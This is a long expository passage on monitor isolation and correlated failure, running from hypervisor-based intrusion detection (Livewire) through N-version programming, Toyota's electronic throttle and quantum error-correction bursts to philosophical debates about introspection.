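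A detector elsewhere on the network is much better isolated, but it has to infer what is happening inside the host from the host's traffic. An intruder can send traffic whose effect on the host is hard to work out.

In Garfinkel and Rosenblum's alternative, virtual machine introspection, the detector works through the hypervisor, beneath the guest operating system. It can read all of the virtual machine's memory, its processor registers and the state of its devices. Software in the virtual machine can't write to the detector's memory unless the hypervisor has a flaw.

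The detector's position also determines what happens when it crashes. If it runs as an ordinary program on the host, the computer usually keeps running unmonitored, because the detector depends on the operating system to restart it and cannot suspend that system until then. If it runs in the kernel, a crash may bring down the whole computer or give an attacker a way in. When a network detector crashes, traffic normally continues unchecked, since cutting the connection would affect every computer that shares it. A hypervisor can pause the monitored virtual machine until the detector restarts.

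A supervisor can safely pause a file server, but pausing a boiler's control program while the fuel valve is open leaves the burner on. The boiler's supervisor would have to close the valve first.

An outage in 2024 showed the risk of putting a monitor in the kernel. A faulty update to a product from the security company CrowdStrike brought down more than eight million Windows devices, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services*. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a preview of features that would let security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary applications do. This should reduce the damage a failed monitor can do to the computer. By Garfinkel and Rosenblum's reasoning, it could also make the monitor easier for an intruder with administrator privileges to attack, unless Windows gives the monitor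 special protection.

### Turning raw memory into evidence

A hypervisor can observe everything in a virtual machine's memory, but only as numbers at physical addresses. Rules for detecting intruders refer to files, running programs and network connections. Researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, bridged it with a software library that interprets the memory using knowledge of how the guest operating system stores its data.

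A simple example is listing the programs that are running. Jain, Baig and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of introspection methods, describe the usual approach:

1. The detector obtains the layout of the record that the guest kernel keeps for each running program, and the address of the first record. Livewire took such details from the kernel's debugging information.
2. It translates that address into a physical one and reads the memory there.
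3. It interprets the bytes at known positions within the record as the program's name, owner and so on.
4. One position holds the address of the next record, so the detector can work its way through the whole list.

The monitor has a lot of data to interpret. In one version of Linux, each program's record has more than fifty fields, and one running kernel contained 29,488 core records of 231 types. Garfinkel and Rosenblum saved work by adapting a tool that engineers use to examine Linux after a crash.

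A separate part of Livewire, the policy engine, applies the rules. It can inspect the virtual machine's state, request a notification when a particular area of memory changes, and suspend or restart the machine. Most of the rules that ran periodically took fewer than fifty lines of code.

### What Livewire caught

Garfinkel and Rosenblum wrote six sets of rules as examples. Their "lie detector" got a list of running programs from the guest and compared it with what Livewire found in memory. A mismatch suggested that an intruder had tampered with the guest to hide something. A second set compared the code of running programs with known good copies. A third searched all of memory for text typical of malicious software, and a fourth looked for programs with an unusual kind of low-level network access.

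These four ran at intervals, while the other two acted immediately. One made the kernel's code and its most important tables read-only in the hypervisor's memory map, where the guest could not undo this, and halted the virtual machine if anything tried to change them. The other stopped the network card from switching to a mode that captures other computers' traffic.

In tests with publicly available attack software, the read-only marks stopped every program that tried to install a hidden entrance in the kernel. The network rule stopped all the eavesdropping tools. The lie detector worked especially well against rootkits, which conceal an intruder's presence, because every rootkit in the tests could hide running programs. The text search found every attack whose signature it had, sometimes before the attack started. At first it also raised false alarms, because signatures such as "adore",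 the name of one rootkit, were too general for a search of all memory. The two immediate rules caused no measurable slowdown while nothing triggered them.

These results show that introspection can catch real attacks with acceptable overhead. They provide little evidence about intruders who know how Livewire works, because Garfinkel and Rosenblum changed the attack software only enough to run it. The rules that ran at intervals could also miss anything an intruder did and undid between checks. Jain and colleagues found the same weakness in later detectors. Searching a kernel's memory could take from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, and checking every write as it happened would have been far too slow.

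### Evidence that an intruder can arrange

Bauman, Ayoade and Lin (2015), in *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring*, describe any security monitor as a function

*M*(*S*, *P*) → {true, false},

where *M* is the monitoring mechanism, *S* is the state it observes and *P* is the policy it applies. An intruder who controls a detector's host may be able to corrupt all three. Placing the detector beneath the host protects *M* and *P*, provided the hypervisor is sound. It protects *S* only in part, because *S* is still the contents of the guest's memory, and an intruder in control of the guest can write there.

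For example, an intruder might leave one of the kernel's tables untouched but make the kernel use a different one. A detector that keeps checking the original table will find nothing wrong. Livewire blocked the most obvious versions of this attack by locking the structures that tell the kernel which table to use, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledged that many other structures remained unprotected. The boiler's checker could fail in the same way if it read the temperature from a memory location that the control program had stopped updating.

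Introspection therefore gives a monitor strong isolation but less independent evidence. The monitor collects the evidence itself but interprets it by assuming that the monitored system follows its usual conventions. Jain and colleagues found that every existing solution to the semantic gap assumed a benign guest operating system, even though people often used introspection because they distrusted the guest. In their view, researchers had solved the engineering problem of interpreting memory but not the security problem of interpreting it when the guest is hostile.

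Some researchers have found a partial answer by altering the fields of a kernel record and noting which values crashed the kernel. A detector can then recognise records by the properties the kernel needs to run. An intruder who changed those properties to disguise a record would crash the computer. This method may mistake other data for a record, but it relies much less on the guest behaving as expected.

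Reading the guest's memory also gives an intruder a way to affect the detector. If an intruder arranges a list of records in a loop, a detector that doesn't check for loops will follow it forever. An intruder might even use malformed data to exploit a bug in the detector and take control of it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore recommended treating everything from the guest as potentially harmful. In Livewire, the library that interprets memory runs as a separate process with few privileges, and the policy engine can stop and restart it if it hangs. So even with a hypervisor in between, seeing more of the guest can make a monitor less isolated from it.

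### Isolation relative to a lower layer

A supervisor, a separation kernel and a hypervisor each isolate a monitor by running beneath both it and the monitored system and controlling what the two can do to each other. A monitor on a shared machine is therefore isolated only as long as the layer beneath it works. Livewire's isolation from the guest depends on the hypervisor, which depends in turn on the processor and its built-in software. An intruder who controls any of these can switch off the detector, however well it is protected from the guest.

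Adding a layer can still be worthwhile if it is easier to get right than the system above it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that a hypervisor is easier to get right than an operating system because it has a simpler interface and some hypervisors contained only about 30,000 lines of code. Jain and colleagues give figures for Xen, a larger hypervisor, which had half a million lines to Linux's twelve million. Between 2006 and early 2014, people reported 24 security flaws in Xen and 903 in Linux. Xen had roughly 48 reported flaws per million lines and Linux had 75, so most of the difference in total flaws comes from Xen's smaller size. The comparison is rough, since the reports cover many versions of each program and more people may have been looking for flaws in Linux.

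The trusted layer can also be larger than it looks. Livewire's hypervisor ran as a program on an ordinary copy of Linux, which supplied its device drivers, so anyone relying on the prototype had to trust that entire operating system as well as the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum suggested reducing this risk by disabling the Linux host's network connection or using a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware.

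A designer can also trust a different layer. Some AMD processors have a feature called SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the hypervisor. This suits a company that rents a computer and doesn't trust the computer's owner. But the encryption also stops a detector like Livewire from reading that memory through the hypervisor, so monitoring the virtual machine requires its cooperation or another source of evidence.

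Even a correct memory map doesn't cover everything that programs share. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and programs in different partitions often use the same ones. Shared caches and memory have let partitions affect one another, or have leaked information between them, even when neither could read or write the other's data directly.

### What vendors and certifiers promise

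Chip makers deal with these limits partly by publishing a threat model, which states the attacks a product should resist. In two security bulletins, *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* and *TDXRay*, AMD responds to research on what a hypervisor can learn about a guest through shared hardware. It classes such leaks as outside the threat model for SEV-SNP and advises programmers to write software whose running time does not depend on secret data. But it has added related features to its newer Zen 5 processors, according to AMD's *SNPeek*.

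AMD fixes flaws that fall within its threat model, including some in the layer that provides the isolation. In February, AMD (2026) listed a fault in a processor's built-in code that could let a malicious guest write to the host's memory, and another in the isolation of resources shared within a chip. In May, AMD (2026) published fixes for flaws affecting SEV-SNP and the security processor that supports it. A single flaw of this kind can remove a monitor's protection on every machine of the same design, even if the monitor's developers made no mistake.

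Certification can increase confidence in the lower layer. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (2025) reports that the hypervisor used in Android phones has reached level 5 of SESIP, a certification scheme based on the European standard EN 17927. An independent laboratory, Dekra, tested its resistance to highly skilled, well-funded attackers who might have inside knowledge. Google says it will require phone makers to use isolation that meets the same standard for various security functions.

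The certificate is better evidence than the maker's own assurance, and it was based on analysis as well as attempted break-ins. Anderson's objection to tiger teams still applies to the break-ins, because a failed attack does not prove that no attack can succeed. Some small kernels can be proved to meet their specifications. Researchers in Australia proved this for the code of the seL4 kernel in 2009, though their proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

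A certified layer can also be part of an insecure system. The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 but withdrew them in 2011. It explained that a kernel meeting them did not by itself give enough confidence in the security of the larger system.

Physical access is a further limit. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* concerns an attack by someone who can reach the computer's circuit board, and AMD plans no fix because its threat model excludes such attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a different attack that also requires physical access, as an extra precaution, though the threat model did not require them. Excluding physical access is reasonable for a computer in a guarded data centre, but it would be harder to justify for a boiler in a cellar, where anyone who services it can open the case.

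## When the monitor and the monitored system fail together

A supervisor program can isolate the boiler's checker from the program it monitors, but cannot stop a voltage dip or a shared programming mistake from making both fail. Engineers treat whether the two fail independently as a separate question, which they study using probabilities.

### Joint failure and covariance

Call each occasion when the boiler's water is too hot a demand. Let *p* be the probability that the controller fails on a demand, and *q* the probability that the checker does. Then

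P(both fail) = *pq* + Cov(*A*, *B*).

Here *A* is 1 if the controller fails and 0 otherwise, and *B* is defined the same way for the checker. Their covariance is the average of *AB* minus the product of their averages. Since *AB* is 1 only when both fail, its average is the probability of a joint failure.

The covariance is zero exactly when the failures are independent. If the controller has failed, the checker also fails with probability *q* + Cov(*A*, *B*)/*p*. If each device fails once in 1,000 demands and the covariance is only 0.0001, the checker fails about one time in ten when the controller has failed, which is when the householder needs it.

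Safety engineers often estimate this effect with the beta-factor model. It divides each device's failures into those that happen to it alone and those from causes that disable both devices. The share from common causes is *β*. For two devices that each fail with probability *p*,

P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*².

If each device fails once in 1,000 demands and *β*, the share of failures with a common cause, is zero, both fail together once in a million demands. If *β* is 10 percent, common causes contribute 0.0001 to the probability of joint failure and independent failures contribute less than 0.000001, so both fail about once in 10,000 demands, or a hundred times as often. Cutting *β* to 1 percent reduces joint failures to about one in 90,000 demands, which is still about 11 times the rate with no common causes.

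The model assumes that *β* stays the same when the devices improve, so halving *p* roughly halves the probability of a joint failure. In the earlier boiler calculation, the shared cause had a fixed probability, and better devices hardly helped. The right assumption depends on the cause. A better-made switch may resist damp as well as wear, but it will not work any better in a power cut.

Engineers can rarely check the result by testing. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calculates that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. By the same arithmetic, one in a million requires about 4.6 million. Testing each device to one in 1,000 and multiplying the rates assumes that the devices fail independently, which is what the engineer needs to establish. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification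 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify that assumption at very high levels of reliability.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so a second copy doesn't protect against them the way a spare switch protects against wear. In the 1970s, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write programs to one specification without talking to each other, the programs run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority result. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) repeats the method's underlying conjecture that independent work will greatly reduce the probability of identical faults.

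In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program to decide from radar echoes whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

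Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared a program's 241 results with those of a separate program that had already undergone several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight failed together. If failures were independent, the programs' separate failure rates would determine *P*₀, the probability that no program fails on an input, and *P*₁, the probability that exactly one does. The probability that two or more fail would then be 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of such failures at 127, about a tenth of the observed number.

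Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37, all of them among the 231. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching is unlikely to explain them.

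### The defenders' reply

Avizienis, who had led the work at UCLA, replied that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming at all. He defined it as a strict process, with rules to isolate the teams, a protocol for all communication and a specification written for the purpose. He thought their experiment had measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and his colleagues also pointed to a UCLA project in which six teams had used six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

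In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that they had followed the method as UCLA had published it and that some of their programmers had worked 3,000 miles apart. They also objected that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA project had not published the failure data needed to test for independence. A NASA group tested twenty programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

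Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence in this exchange. Stricter rules might still reduce the number of coincident failures, but nobody had then compared different rules in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the problem they studied, and did not claim that diverse programs were useless.

In their own data, voting substantially reduced failures. A single program failed on average about 700 times in a million inputs, whereas a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once on average. Littlewood and colleagues note that, despite these averages, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

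*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. It found 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among groups of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

### Why separate work is not enough

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 how programs could fail together even if their authors had no influence on one another. Littlewood and colleagues set out the argument. Some demands are harder than others, so let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on demand *x*. Two teams working separately are both wrong on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², which is what independence requires for that demand. But the next demand is unknown, so the overall probability is an average:

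P(both fail) = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It is zero only if all demands are equally hard.

Suppose one boiler demand in 1,000 involves a confusing sequence of readings that half of all programmers would mishandle, and everyone handles the rest correctly. A single program then fails on one demand in 2,000. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one demand in four million, but here both fail on one in 4,000. If the first program fails, the demand must be a confusing one, so the second program has an even chance of failing too.

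Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this argument to teams that must use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. If methods *A* and *B* have difficulties *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ, the covariance between the two replaces the variance. Designers would like this covariance to be negative, so that demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. In a boiler, a second program written in another language may fail on the same readings as the first, whereas a metal strip that bends with heat doesn't use those readings.

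### The rules for reactors and machinery

Nuclear regulators worried about common causes of failure long before Knight and Leveson's experiment. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its predecessor asked reactor makers in early 1969 to search their designs for such causes. General design criteria for reactors followed in 1971. They include Criterion 24 of Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, on separating protection from control. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, still lists the criterion in an index it checked in August 2026.

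A reactor's control system keeps it running normally, and its protection system shuts it down in an emergency. Criterion 24 allows the two systems to share components. But if any single part of the control system fails, or a part common to both systems fails or goes out of service, what remains must still meet all the reliability, redundancy and independence requirements for protection. The criterion also limits connections between the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

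A reactor's protection system might have four pressure sensors and shut the reactor down when any two read too high. If the control system also uses one of those sensors, and it sticks at a low reading, the control system may raise the pressure while the protection system is down a sensor. The protection system can still shut the reactor down using the other three, even if one of them also fails. Sharing a sensor would be unacceptable if there were only two, as it would be in a boiler whose controller and checker use a single thermometer.

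Digital protection systems introduced the problem of shared programming mistakes. According to the National Academies, the NRC assumed in its 1996 guidelines that two digital systems were diverse enough if they differed in programming language, hardware, function, signal and design, including the design team. By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, differences in function and signal are especially valuable because they change which situations are difficult for each system. A different signal also gives the protection system partly independent evidence.

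Outside the nuclear industry, many engineers follow IEC 61508, whose second edition, from 2010, is still current. Under part 1, engineers may treat a control system and a safety system as independent when they decide how much protection each provides, but only if the two meet these conditions:

- The chance that they fail simultaneously is low enough for the level of safety required.
- They use different approaches to achieve the same result.
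- They rely on different technologies.
- They share no parts, services or supplies whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously.
- They share no procedures for operation, maintenance or testing.

A technician who misreads a manual can set both of a boiler's thermostats too high on the same visit, so the two can fail together even if they share no wire or component.

Under Part 2, when one system performs both safety functions and ordinary functions, the designer must treat all its hardware and software as safety-related unless the designer can show that a failure of the ordinary functions cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. On the shared boiler chip, this could mean developing the whole control program to the standard required for the checker. Part 6 gives a method for estimating *β* that awards points for measures such as physical separation, diversity and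 training. The basic values run from 0.5 to 10 percent. Scoring these measures makes engineers look for particular causes, but the resulting *β* is still largely a judgment.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on common cause failures, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists new requirements on the independence of safety assurance, which concern the people who check a design as well as the design.

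### Toyota's electronic throttle

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when her 2005 Toyota Camry did not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, but the car ran across a road and into an embankment. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The Camry had an electronic throttle. A computer read the position of the accelerator pedal and directed a motor that opened a valve to let air into the engine.

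Many other Toyota drivers had reported that their cars sped up on their own. In 2010, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA to examine the cars' electronics. NASA studied the circuits and more than 280,000 lines of code, and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic radiation. In February 2011, the two agencies reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of opening the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents. NHTSA knew of two mechanical causes, sticking accelerator pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal, and thought many of the other drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. It had read the data recorders from 58 crashed cars, and more than half showed no braking.

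NASA warned in its report that the lack of proof against the electronics did not vindicate them, because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such a complex system was free of errors. It also described two faults in the pedal circuits that together could imitate a pressed pedal, but found no evidence that they explained the reported incidents.

*Bookout v. Toyota* came to trial in October 2013. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied the code for the plaintiffs, testified that one software task on the main processor did too many jobs. The court called it Task X. It calculated how far to open the throttle, contained many of the fail-safes meant to catch a faulty throttle, and recorded most of the fault codes.

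In Barr's account, the failure could happen as follows:

1. A single bit changes in the memory where the operating system records which tasks should run, and Task X stops.
2. A different task keeps driving the throttle motor, using the last opening that Task X calculated.
3. The fail-safes inside Task X have stopped too, so they do not react.
4. A watchdog timer should restart the processor if the software hangs. But a routine clock signal keeps resetting the timer, whether or not Task X is alive.

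The car also had a second chip that monitored the main processor. Barr testified that its relevant check depended on a change at the brake pedal. If the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, she might have to take her foot fully off the brake before the check would act, which few people would do in a car accelerating out of control. Philip Koopman, another expert for the plaintiffs, pointed out that the two pedal signals, which were meant to check each other, both passed through one converter on the second chip, so a fault there could corrupt both.

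Nobody showed that a bit had changed in Bookout's car. Barr thought a software fault had more likely than not caused the crash, and said such a fault might leave no trace. Toyota blamed driver error. The jury awarded three million dollars in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

The verdict and the agencies' report do not directly contradict each other. NASA and NHTSA had looked for an electronic cause of the reported incidents and found none. Barr described how one fault could disable the throttle control and many of its safeguards together. His evidence is much stronger as a criticism of the design than as an explanation of this crash.

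The two investigations also relied in part on information from the company and cars they were investigating. Toyota had told NASA that the processor's memory could correct errors, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry had no such memory. He also said that the software in Toyota's data recorders could record a driver's actions incorrectly. If he was right, the records of drivers not braking were weaker evidence than they seemed, because they came from the cars' own electronics.

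### Majority votes among unreliable parts

A checker can be built from parts no better than those of the system it checks. The mathematician John von Neumann showed this in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). One of his basic parts, the majority organ, takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value that at least two of them share. It is also unreliable, outputting the opposite value with probability *ε*.

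Suppose three copies of a circuit feed a majority organ, and each copy is independently wrong with probability *η*. The majority of the inputs is wrong if two or three copies are, which has probability

*m* = 3*η*² − 2*η*³.

The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ errs. So the new error probability is

*η*′ = (1 − *ε*)*m* + *ε*(1 − *m*) = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*m*.

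If each copy is wrong 5 percent of the time and the organ errs 1 percent of the time, the output is wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. Repeating this with three independent copies of the whole arrangement reduces the figure to about 1.1 percent. Further rounds bring it close to 1.03 percent but no lower. The last organ adds its own errors, so the result can never be more reliable than a single organ.

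Repeated voting can stop errors from building up through a long calculation, even though every voter is faulty, but only if *ε* is below one sixth. Above that threshold, the voters add errors faster than they remove them, and the output becomes closer to random.

Each round needs three copies of everything before it, so the number of parts grows very quickly. Von Neumann therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of wires, and read the bundle as 1 if a large enough majority of its wires carried 1. Restoring organs reset stray wires to the majority value. The design also shuffles the wires between stages so that neighbouring errors do not repeatedly coincide. If each organ errs one time in 200, bundles of 1,000 wires give a wrong result about three times in 100, but bundles of 10,000 do so less than once in a billion. The design works only if each organ errs less than about one time in 100.

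All these figures assume that the organs fail independently. If a power cut makes all three copies wrong together one time in 1,000, the majority organ will pass on the error, and adding more copies will not help. Votes among Knight and Leveson's programs failed in the same way whenever most of the programs voting had left out the same angle.

### Checking qubits with qubits

Quantum computers use von Neumann's idea on hardware where the checker and the data are made of the same faulty parts. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control easily disturb it. Reading a qubit directly destroys the combination, so the checker has to detect errors without revealing the data.

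Quantum error correction locates errors by measuring parity, which shows whether neighbouring qubits agree but not what their values are. In the simplest case, three data qubits hold one piece of information. One measure qubit compares data qubits 1 and 2, and another compares 2 and 3. If only the first comparison changes, data qubit 1 has probably flipped. If only the second changes, it was probably data qubit 3, and if both change, it was probably data qubit 2.

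The measure qubits make errors too, so the computer repeats the comparisons many times. A misreading typically appears in one round and disappears in the next, while a flipped data qubit changes the comparison until something corrects it. An ordinary computer, called the decoder, uses the whole pattern to work out which errors are most likely. Larger codes also compare the phases of qubits, because a qubit's phase can go wrong as well as its value.

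A group of qubits that protects one piece of information in this way is called a logical qubit. The guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) states the theorem behind the method. If the error rate of the physical qubits is below a threshold, a larger code lowers the logical error rate, in principle without limit. Above the threshold, encoding adds more errors than it corrects. For the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid, the guide gives an upper bound on the threshold of about 10.9 percent in an idealised case. The threshold falls to roughly 1 percent when the checking operations are as noisy as the data.

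A group at Google reported clear performance below this threshold in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). The size of a surface code depends on its distance *d*, which is the width of the grid of data qubits. Below the threshold, the logical error rate *ε*_*d* should follow

*ε*_*d* ∝ (*p*/*p*_thr)^((*d*+1)/2),

where *p* is the physical error rate and *p*_thr is the threshold. Each increase of two in the distance therefore divides the logical error rate by the same factor.

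The researchers compared codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a chip of superconducting qubits. The largest code used 101 noisy qubits, of which 49 were data qubits, 48 were measure qubits that checked for errors, and four removed a particular kind of error. Each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, down to 0.143 percent per cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit kept its information for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

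### The floor under the error rate

If this trend continued, ten more increases in distance would divide the error rate by about 2,000. To test whether anything would stop the trend, the Google group used a repetition code, a longer version of the three-qubit example. This code corrects only one of the two kinds of error, so it can reach a much larger distance with the same number of qubits.

Over 5.5 hours, the group ran 20 billion cycles at distances up to 29. Up to distance 11, each increase cut the error rate by a factor of about 8.4. Beyond distance 15, the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at about one in ten billion cycles. The worst failures came from six bursts, roughly one an hour, each of which disturbed about thirty neighbouring qubits at once. A code can correct many scattered errors, but not so many simultaneous errors in one place. An older chip had bursts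 every ten seconds or so, which kept its error rate at around one in a million.

The cause of the hourly bursts was unknown in 2024. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues traced bursts of this kind to radiation striking the silicon substrate that all the qubits sit on (*Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, 2025). An impact sends vibrations through the silicon, which break up pairs of electrons in the superconducting metal of many qubits. The loose electrons lower the qubits' frequencies by up to 3 megahertz for about a millisecond. A shift of one megahertz is enough to rotate a qubit's phase by a full turn in one error-correction cycle.

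Kurilovich and colleagues recorded 101 bursts in two hours by watching sixty qubits at once. They also ran a repetition code on one part of the chip while monitoring the qubits next to it. Phase errors in the monitored qubits closely matched the errors the code detected, in time and place. This is strong evidence that the shared silicon caused both.

Google's engineers had already made the bursts rarer and shorter by changing the metal in the qubits so that loose electrons could not easily cross a critical junction. The remaining bursts came from an effect that does not require the electrons to cross. Kurilovich and colleagues suggest adding traps for the vibrations or the loose electrons. These would target the common cause of the errors, whereas a larger code mainly helps with independent errors.

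Error rates have fallen sharply since then. In October 2026, Quantinuum announced that its 98-qubit Helios computer, which uses electrically charged atoms, had stored information with about five errors per million cycles. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 per million for Google's Willow chip in comparable tests. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that each increase in distance cut Helios's errors about twelvefold, and that the best code needed only 37 physical qubits per logical qubit. The error rate for a simple operation between two logical qubits was about ten times higher than for storage.

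Google improved the preparation of "magic states", which a quantum computer uses up in some operations. The computer checks for signs of error during preparation and discards any attempt that shows one. This cut errors about fortyfold, but only 8 percent of attempts survived, according to Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026). Discarding an attempt is easier than repairing it because the checker only has to detect that something is wrong. Discarding is practical here because the computer can try again, which a car with an open throttle cannot do.

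Charged atoms held above a chip should be less exposed to vibrations in its silicon, but they share lasers and electric fields, which could disturb many of them together. The Helios result is little evidence of how often that happens, because its error rate is about 50,000 times higher than the floor Google found with the repetition code. Shared disturbances as rare as Google's hourly bursts could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary errors.

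## Minds and machines that monitor themselves

Introspection is a person's awareness of her own thoughts and experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether a person needs a separate checker to notice a mistake in her own thinking, and nobody can point to one the way an engineer can point to the qubits that do the checking on Google's chip.

### A thought and the awareness of it

Suppose a woman on a train thinks she has left the boiler on, and is aware of thinking so. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held that the thought and the awareness are separate states, and that the brain produces the awareness by scanning the thought. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he allowed that a machine can scan itself, but only in the sense that a man can eat himself. The scanner must be distinct from whatever it is scanning, just as the man's mouth must be distinct from whatever it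 is eating.

Armstrong had already published a more formal argument in 1963. Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. If two things share no parts, either could exist without the other.
2. The householder's awareness of her thought shares no parts with the thought.
3. So she could have the thought without being aware of it, or believe she was having the thought when she wasn't.

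The first premise comes from the philosopher David Hume. Sunburn looks like a counterexample, since it cannot exist without sunshine. Barz replies that this is only because the word "sunburn" means a skin condition caused by the sun. The condition itself could have had another cause.

If Armstrong is right, the householder might text a neighbour about the boiler without being aware of the thought that made her do it. But this distinctness is much weaker than the separation a monitor needs, because two things that could exist apart may still nearly always fail together. The premise also covers only things with no parts in common, so it does not apply to a controller and a checker that share a power supply.

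The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought Armstrong's view led to an absurdity, which he called self-blindness. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, explain that a self-blind person understands what a belief is, just as a blind person can understand what she cannot see, but has no introspective access to her own beliefs. If introspection were an inner sense, a person could presumably lose it and stay as rational as before. Shoemaker argued that no rational creature could be self-blind.

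One of Shoemaker's arguments concerns changes of mind. Suppose the neighbour replies that the radiators are cold. The householder now has evidence against her belief that the boiler is on, and if she is rational, she will try to resolve the conflict. Shoemaker held that she can do this rationally only if she knows what she believes. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) include the obvious objection that her brain might adjust her beliefs automatically. They also include the reply that she may take a specific step to resolve the conflict, such as asking the neighbour to look at the burner, and that this makes sense only if she has beliefs about her beliefs.

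The reply is not decisive, because wanting to know whether the boiler is on would also be a good reason to ask, and that is a question about the boiler.

Shoemaker also argued from the oddity of saying "The boiler is on, but I don't believe it is". The philosopher G. E. Moore had pointed out that such a sentence could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. A rational person who lacked introspection could see this too, so whenever she would answer yes to "Is the boiler on?", she would also answer yes to "Do you believe it's on?". She would talk just like someone who knew her own beliefs, and Shoemaker concluded that she did know them. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox* (2003) objects that this confuses self-knowledge with introspection. The person may know what she believes, but she has worked it out without looking inward, so she might still lack an inner sense.

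Shoemaker claimed that a rational person's belief and her awareness of it are not wholly distinct. Shoemaker (2010), in *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, declines to defend the view, which he loosely calls Cartesian, that the mind is transparent to itself, so that people know everything in it. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, accepts for the sake of argument that self-blindness is impossible, but denies that this shows the belief and the awareness to be the same thing or parts of one another. Self-blindness might instead be impossible because of how rational thinking works.

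Another view is that a conscious state represents itself. The philosopher Franz Brentano wrote in 1874 that someone who hears a tone is also aware, in the same act, of hearing it. Uriah Kriegel has defended a modern version. On this view, the householder's conscious thought is about both the boiler and itself, so it needs no scanner. According to Barz, some philosophers similarly hold that, for certain beliefs about experiences, the experience is literally part of the belief. This would make the second premise of Armstrong's argument false.

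A monitor can be part of a system and still be wrong about it. For example, a computer file can contain a line that gives the file's length, and that line may stay the same, and so become wrong, when someone deletes half of the rest. If the whole file disappears, the line goes too, so it can't be used to detect the loss.

The three views would describe the same householder differently if she texted her neighbour with no awareness of her thought. Armstrong would say her inner scanner had missed the thought. Shoemaker could say she was not being fully rational, and a defender of self-representation could say the thought was unconscious. Finding such a person would therefore not settle the dispute.

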